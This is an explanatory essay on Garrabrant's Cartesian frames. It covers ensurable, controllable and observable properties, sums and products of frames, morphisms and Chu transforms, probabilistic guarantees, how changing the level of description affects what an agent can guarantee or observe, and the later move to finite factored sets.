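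In Garrabrant's slides, the frame of the informed agent, who sees the weather, is the product of two frames, one whose only environment is rain and one whose only environment is sun. In each, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella. The agent in the rain frame can ensure the twelve sets that contain ur or nr, and the agent in the sun frame can ensure the twelve that contain us or ns. The informed agent can ensure the nine sets that meet both conditions. The sum of the same two frames has four options and one environment, so its agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella. This all-powerful agent can ensure the 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 sets that meet at least one of the conditions.

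### Control from two games without any

The rule for products carries over to controllables. An agent controls S when it can ensure both S and its complement, and each of these is ensurable in the product exactly when it is ensurable in both factors. The rule for sums does not carry over, so the controllables of a sum need not be the union of the controllables of its two summands. Garrabrant's post originally claimed that they were, but Ramana Kumar found a counterexample, which appears in the comments.

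Kumar's first matrix is Alice's button frame with different letters, and the second is a button that counts as pressed only if both people press it. Call them the "either" button and the "both" button. Alice controls neither. She can't prevent a press on the first, and on the second she can ensure {N} by refraining but can't ensure {P}. In the sum, she also chooses which button to use. Each column now gives Bob's behaviour at the "either" button, followed by his behaviour at the "both" button:

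| Alice | press, press | press, refrain | refrain, press | refrain, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "either", press | P | P | P | P |
| "either", refrain | P | P | N | N |
| "both", press | P | N | P | N |
| "both", refrain | N | N | N | N |

The top row ensures {P} and the bottom row ensures {N}, so Alice controls both properties. Each button gives her one of these guarantees, which is how control can appear in a sum when neither part has it.

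Garrabrant deleted the claim, called it a danger of "trivial" proofs, and explained that early versions of the theory had dealt only with ensurables. The definition of control by morphisms contains an even smaller counterexample. Under that definition, S is controllable in C exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S ⊕ 1_{W∖S} to C. For S = {P}, the two parts are one-cell frames, one containing P and the other N. Neither frame's agent controls anything, but the sum of the two frames is the frame of the pair.

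### Which statements survive a morphism

The one-cell frame containing P can also represent a bystander. A morphism from the bystander's frame to Alice's sends the bystander's only option to pressing, and a morphism back sends the bystander's only environment to "Bob presses". The two agents can therefore ensure exactly the same sets, {P} and W. But the bystander observes {P} because it has only one option, while Alice does not, because the column where Bob refrains contains both P and N.

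*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* uses a frame of the same shape to show that "at least as strong" covers two different advantages. Alice has an option that the bystander lacks. The bystander is in effect promised that Bob will press, and so has fewer environments to worry about.

Mathematicians call Cartesian frames Chu spaces and their morphisms Chu transforms. Johan van Benthem's *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (2000) determines which first-order statements these maps preserve. Such statements are built with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over single options and single environments. The theorem is about matrices with yes-or-no entries, so to apply it to a frame, we fix a property S and replace each world with "yes" if it is in S and "no" if it isn't. In the presentation by Garrabrant and colleagues, a morphism remains a morphism, with the same two functions, when worlds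 merge in this way.

A *flow formula* is a statement built from "a·e is in S" and "a·e is not in S" using "and", "or", "there is an option" and "for every environment". A morphism from C to D preserves all such statements because g maps each option a in C to an option g(a) in D that can play the same role, and h maps each environment f in D to an environment h(f) in C, which the statement about C already covers. Preserving "for every option" would require a function from D's options back to C's, which a morphism doesn't provide.

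Van Benthem's harder result is the converse, that any first-order statement preserved by every Chu transform is logically equivalent to a flow formula. For finite yes-or-no matrices, a transform from one matrix to another exists exactly when the second satisfies every flow formula without free variables that the first satisfies.

"S is ensurable" is the flow formula "there is an option a such that, for every environment e, a·e is in S". Preventability replaces "in S" with "not in S", and controllability joins the two formulas with "and". Reversing the quantifiers gives a weaker condition, "for every environment there is an option", which is also a flow formula, so morphisms preserve it too. Observability begins with "for any two options", which the form doesn't allow. No rewording can turn it into a flow formula, because the morphism from the bystander to Alice doesn't preserve the observability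 of {P}.

A morphism preserves more when its map g reaches every option of D. Parente (2024), in *Properties Preserved by Classes of Chu Transforms*, shows that we may then add "for every option" to the permitted vocabulary, and that the first-order statements preserved by all such morphisms are exactly the ones we can write with this larger vocabulary. These morphisms also preserve observability. Any two options of D are g(a0) and g(a1) for some options a0 and a1 of C, and if a carries out "a0 if S, and a1 if not" in C, then g(a) carries out "g(a0) if S, and g(a1) if not" in D. So a morphism can fail to preserve an observable only if D has options that g doesn't reach.

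Parente's main theorem concerns a weaker requirement, density, which Džamonja and Väänänen introduced in 2021 to compare systems of logic. A map is dense if, whenever some option of D gives S in an environment, some option that g reaches also gives S there. Dense maps preserve flow formulas even if they also contain "no option gives S in environment e", but they need not preserve observability. For example, the map from the bystander to Alice is dense for {P}, because it reaches pressing, which gives P whatever Bob does. It doesn't reach refraining, the option that makes the button depend on Alice when Bob holds back.

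## How the choice of model changes what is guaranteed, and what the idea has been used for

A guarantee in a Cartesian frame covers only the columns of the matrix, so it matters which columns we include. For example, we can add one possible environment to the frame for the agent at the window, who sees the weather before deciding about the umbrella. In the new environment, a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. Nobody is there to carry an umbrella or leave one at home, so every option leads to the same new world, m.

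| | r (rain) | s (sun) | m (meteor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |
| u↔r | ur | ns | m |
| u↔s | nr | us | m |

This agent controls nothing, because no property is both ensurable and preventable. Every row contains m, so any property the agent can ensure must contain m, and any property it can prevent must leave m out.

If m is one of the five worlds but does not appear in the matrix, the agent can ensure 18 of the 32 properties, prevent 18 and control 8. Those 8 are its four old controllables, each with and without m added. With the meteor column in the matrix, the agent can ensure 9 properties, prevent 9 and control none. It can still prevent "there is an umbrella", {ur, us}, by leaving the umbrella at home, but it can no longer ensure that there is one.

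An agent controls a property only if, in every column, its choice can change whether the property holds, so a single column where its choice makes no difference removes all control. The matrix doesn't record how likely each column is, so a meteor strike that makes the agent's choice irrelevant removes control whether its odds are one in a trillion or one in two. Almost any real agent has such a column, since a person might have died in infancy and a machine might never have been switched on.

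The agent observes the same eight properties with or without the meteor column. One of them is {m}, "the meteor strikes", even though the agent doesn't exist in that column. This {m} counts as observable because all the agent's options give the same result there, so any of them carries out every conditional policy in that column.

### Assuming the meteor away

Garrabrant offers two ways to handle this result. One is to treat the ensurables, perhaps together with the preventables, as the agent's outputs, without requiring them to be controllable. The agent can't ensure that it has an umbrella, but it can ensure {ur, us, m}, "if there is no meteor, there is an umbrella". The other is to *assume* that there is no meteor by deleting its column, which restores the agent's original controllables.

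In this example, the two replies give the same information. Let S be a set of worlds that doesn't contain m. With the meteor column deleted, the agent controls S exactly when it can ensure both "S or meteor" and "not S or meteor" in the full matrix. An option that stays inside S in rain and sun stays inside S ∪ {m} in all three columns, and the converse holds because m appears only in the third column.

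But if every ensurable property counts as an output, so does W. That brings back Kenny's complaint about Moscow, which the notion of control had resolved.

Assuming a property can delete environments in which the property could still hold. Garrabrant defines the operation for properties as well as for columns, and assuming a property S keeps only the columns that lie wholly inside S. Assuming "no meteor" therefore keeps rain and sun. But suppose the agent at the window assumes that the umbrella will match the weather, {ur, ns}. The agent can spoil the match in both rain and sun, so neither column lies wholly inside the set, and the operation deletes both. The agent then has options but no environments, and it vacuously controls everything. Rohin Shah points out that the operation deletes columns that do not settle the property, and nothing in the remaining frame can restore them. A second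 version deletes only the columns that lie wholly outside S, so it would keep rain and sun. The two versions agree when each column settles the property by itself, as every column settles whether there is a meteor.

Garrabrant also proves that assuming S gives the same frame as putting the agent in a team with 1_S, the bystander who was promised S. This shows the weakness of the operation, because nobody in the frame has to keep the promise. Deleting a column never takes away a guarantee, so an agent can always gain control by assuming more. Assuming away the sun is formally just as legitimate as assuming away the meteor. We need probabilities to say that the meteor is too unlikely to worry about and the sun isn't.

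### Guarantees with a probability attached

The obvious fix is to put a probability on each column and call S ensurable if some option makes it true with probability at least θ. If the meteor has a one-in-a-million chance, an agent that takes the umbrella has it with probability 0.999999. With θ = 0.99, the agent once again controls whether it has an umbrella.

Some of the earlier results change when ensuring only requires meeting a probability threshold. An option that ensures both S and T outright also ensures S ∩ T, but an option that meets the threshold for S and for T may not meet it for S ∩ T. Suppose that under every option, rain and the meteor each have probability 0.1 and sun has probability 0.8. Then "no rain" and "no meteor" each have probability 0.9, but the probability that both hold is only 0.8.

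The theorem that no property is both controllable and observable still holds if θ is above one half. If S holds with probability at least θ under one option and fails with probability at least θ under another, then some column must have S holding under the first option and failing under the second. That column is mixed, so S is not observable. At θ = 0.5, the theorem fails. If rain and sun are equally likely and there is no meteor, every option both ensures and prevents rain to that standard, so the agent at the window both observes and controls rain.

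Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability for later work. They want a measure over environments so that the framework can express claims such as "the agent chooses an action that maximises expected utility". One of their examples, Newcomb's problem, suggests that adding one won't be straightforward. An agent may take one box or two, and a predictor has put money in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The rows are the agent's two choices and the columns are the two states of the box. Decision theorists disagree about whether the probability of a column should be allowed to vary with the row, and choosing fixed weights for the columns would mean taking a side.

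*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) introduces probability at a different point. Marks treats a large language model as a simulator of many characters and replaces the matrix with an array that has one dimension for each agent. A property is *manageable* for an agent if the agent has an option that, in every environment, makes the property true with probability at least θ. The probability is meant to account for what the other agents do.

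Manageability works for Alice and the button. She can't guarantee that the button stays unpressed, because Bob may press it. But if Bob refrains with probability 0.95, she can manage it at θ = 0.9 by refraining herself. Manageability doesn't help with the meteor, because the definition still contains "in every environment", and the chance of an umbrella in the meteor's column is zero. Avoiding this problem would require counting the meteor as another agent. Marks doesn't explain where the probabilities come from, and the rest of the paper doesn't use manageability.

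### The atmosphere as an agent

Guarantees also depend on how much detail the worlds contain. In Shah's example, the Earth's atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and its environment determines whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if sunlight is trapped and the ice melts, neutral if only one of these happens, and cool if neither does.

| | ice melts | ice stays |
|---|---|---|
| trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
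| let it escape | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can ensure "neutral or warmer" by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent "hot" by letting the sunlight escape. But both rows contain the neutral world, so the atmosphere controls nothing. Of the eight properties, it can ensure three and prevent another three, but it can neither ensure nor prevent {neutral} or {hot, cool}.

Shah also describes the same situation with four worlds, YY, YN, NY and NN. The first letter shows whether sunlight was trapped and the second whether the ice melted. The rows are now {YY, YN} and {NY, NN}, which have no world in common. The matrix is the first umbrella matrix with different labels, so the atmosphere can ensure seven properties, prevent seven and control two ("sunlight is trapped" and "sunlight is not trapped").

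Blurring the description changes no guarantee about a property that both descriptions can express, even though the atmosphere seems to have lost its control. *A coarse property is ensurable exactly when the matching fine property is.* Let p be the function that sends each fine world to its coarse version, so that p sends YY to hot, YN and NY to neutral, and NN to cool. Given a set T of coarse worlds, let S be the set of all fine worlds that p sends into T. By the definition of S, a cell a·e lies in S exactly when p(a·e) lies in T. So the row of a lies wholly inside S exactly when its coarse version lies wholly inside T. The same is true of rows wholly outside, so the result also holds for preventables and controllables.

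"Neutral or warmer", for example, matches {YY, YN, NY}, which the atmosphere can ensure but not prevent under either description. The missing property, "sunlight is trapped" ({YY, YN}), has no coarse counterpart because the coarse description combines YN and NY into "neutral".

Describing the possible worlds in less detail sometimes leaves an agent's guarantees unchanged. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a person who may ask for chocolate or not, without knowing whether the kitchen has apples or oranges, or whether it has any chocolate. The possible worlds are that the person gets an apple, an orange or a chocolate. By not asking, the person can ensure fruit, but no choice ensures chocolate. If we record only how much the person enjoys the snack (2 for either fruit, 3 for chocolate), the person can still ensure a 2 but not a 3.

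A reader of the first post raised the opposite extreme. The laws of physics at the smallest scale don't send two different states to the same state, so a description in full physical detail would put a different world in every cell. The rows would then never overlap, and any agent with at least two options, whether a person or the atmosphere, would control which of them it took. The reader concluded that W has to be a simplified, large-scale model for the theory to describe anything interesting. This seems right, and it means that "the atmosphere controls nothing" and "the atmosphere controls whether sunlight is trapped" don't conflict, because each is about the atmosphere under a particular description, which somebody has to choose.

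### A prime detector that gets warm

Observability behaves differently, because an agent may observe more when we leave details out. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives the example of an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which uses energy and makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can answer "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. It can also waste energy and then give either answer. In the matrix, P and N stand for a prime and a nonprime number, A and I for an accurate and an inaccurate answer, and H and C for hot and cool.

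| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

To observe whether the number is prime, the AI would need an option that matches the third row for primes and the fourth row for other numbers. That row would be PAC, NAC, which means a correct answer every time without any heat. No such row exists, so the AI doesn't observe primality. Deleting the third letter turns the missing row into PA, NA, which the AI does have. The six rows reduce to four, which cover every combination, so primality is observable.

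The AI controls whether its answer is accurate under both descriptions, by the result about matching properties. In the detailed description, it can therefore ensure that its answer is correct without observing, in this theory's sense, what it was asked about.

Removing detail from a model affects ensurability and observability differently, because ensuring S only requires worlds to fall inside S, while the conditional policies needed to observe S require worlds to be equal. If a·e and a0·e are the same fine world, they are also the same coarse world, so a property that is observable in the fine model stays observable in the coarse one. A property can also be observable only in the coarse model, because worlds that differ only in temperature become equal once temperature is dropped.

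Garrabrant takes the example to show that observation is relative to a level of description, though one could instead take it to refute the definition, since a machine that reliably sorts primes from other numbers has surely noticed which is which. Something inside an agent differs when it follows a conditional policy rather than a constant one, and we call the agent an observer when our description leaves out that difference. I think most readers will accept this when the difference is the heat of a processor. It is harder to accept when the description includes the agent's thoughts, because a person who looks at the rain and then takes the umbrella has a different thought from one who always takes it, and so by this definition may not observe the rain.

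In the chess game, Alice gained observables when her first move became part of the environment. The detector's gain came from ignoring the heat, which is a different kind of change. A reader noted that moving part of an agent's choice into the environment keeps the same worlds in the matrix, whereas ignoring the heat reduces eight worlds to four. Moving choices into the environment therefore could not produce the coarse detector.

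### Where the choice comes from

Shah chose the atmosphere because it shouldn't be modelled as an agent, so that readers would focus on the rule rather than their intuitions about agents. The atmosphere, modelled in detail, and the person with the umbrella have the same matrix up to relabelling, so no definition based on the matrix alone could classify only one of them as an agent. Shah warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

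The definitions apply only once someone has supplied the rows, which are the agent's options. A commenter objected to this, asking Garrabrant where the freedom to choose is if prior causes settle what happens. If we describe a fully determined world as it is, the agent has only the option it will in fact take, the environment has only its actual state, and the matrix has a single cell, w. The agent then "ensures" every property that is true of w, "prevents" every property that is false of w, and controls nothing.

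Shah accepts that the theory takes choice as fundamental and can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws. On this reading, if we already treat some part of the world as making choices, a frame describes agency from that part's point of view. Garrabrant similarly describes frames as adding a first-person perspective to a third-person set of possible worlds, and suggests thinking of the columns as the agent's uncertainty about how its behaviour determines the world.

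This answers the charge of inconsistency, since a determinist who is deciding whether to take an umbrella still has to compare two rows. But the modeller still has to choose the rows, and adding a row can only add guarantees. When people argue about what someone could have done, they argue about choices such as whether an addict's matrix should have a row for "stop tonight". The definitions assume that this choice has already been made.

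### What people have done with the definitions

Garrabrant hoped that deriving inputs, outputs and time would make them easier to approximate and let the theory handle awkward cases, such as two agents who each decide by predicting the other. He also hoped to separate the features of agency that survive a change of description from those that don't. The theory gave a definite result on this last point, since guarantees about matching properties still hold in a less detailed description, while an agent's failure to observe something may not.

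In their presentation for philosophers, Garrabrant and colleagues focus on levels of description and how agents combine. They never mention ensurables, preventables, controllables or observables, and the closest they come is Jeffrey's definition of an act. They hope to apply their work on levels of description and combining agents to old problems in decision theory. One is Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which is to explain why the best act in a simplified decision problem should also be best in a more detailed one. Another is whether rational individuals can make up an irrational group.

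Marks restates the definitions for many agents but makes little use of them. After the definitions, "ensure" appears only once, in a passage about an agent that builds a successor. The builder must be able to ensure that whatever the successor does, the successor has a proof that doing it achieves the goal. The obstacle to verifying such a successor is the theorem that a formal system of the relevant kind can't prove its own soundness. Marks sets out that argument before "ensure" reappears, without using any result about ensurables.

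Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the posts appeared, reviewed the first post as part of a review of the forum's writing from 2020. Pace credited it with making precise what it is to have more or less agency, in terms of which facts about the world one can force to be true. Pace added that we have no agency over a fact we can't imagine being false. That fits the definition of control, because an agent can't prevent a property that holds in every cell. Pace also wrote that treating constraints as things one could fight gives one more agency. In the theory, this means adding rows to one's own matrix, which helps only if the new options are real. For example, adding a row for persuading the landlord to lower the rent doesn't help a tenant who can't do that.

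One reader was formalising the results in higher-order logic so that a computer could check the proofs. The reader asked whether much would be lost by allowing only finite frames, since the collection of all frames is too large for that system to treat as a set. Garrabrant had mostly imagined finite cases and thought not, but expected infinite frames to matter if the theory were extended to randomised strategies. Computer checking is worthwhile here because the posts label many proofs trivial, and Garrabrant had to withdraw one such claim, about the controllables of a sum, after Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample.

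Garrabrant's work moved on from Cartesian frames within a year. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he said the change came from a doubt about the matrix. A frame assumes that any option can be combined with any environment, so the row and the column can be chosen independently. Garrabrant wanted to derive that independence as well.

The result was the *finite factored set*, a finite set together with a list of partitions of it, where choosing one cell from each partition picks out exactly one element. The four umbrella worlds factor into "is there an umbrella?" and "is it raining?", because each pair of answers identifies exactly one world. They also factor into "is there an umbrella?" and "does the umbrella match the weather?", which gives the matrix of the prankster who runs the weather. In either case, the agent who chooses the umbrella can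 ensure a property exactly when every world in one of the two cells of the umbrella partition has that property.

Garrabrant told Filan that he hoped to carry much of the theory of frames over to factored sets, and that he had versions of subagents and observation that worked there. He did not plan to work much with probability. He felt more confused than before about how to define agents. His usual answer had been that agency is a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's model of it, but factored sets were supposed to explain time in a way that left less room for such influence.
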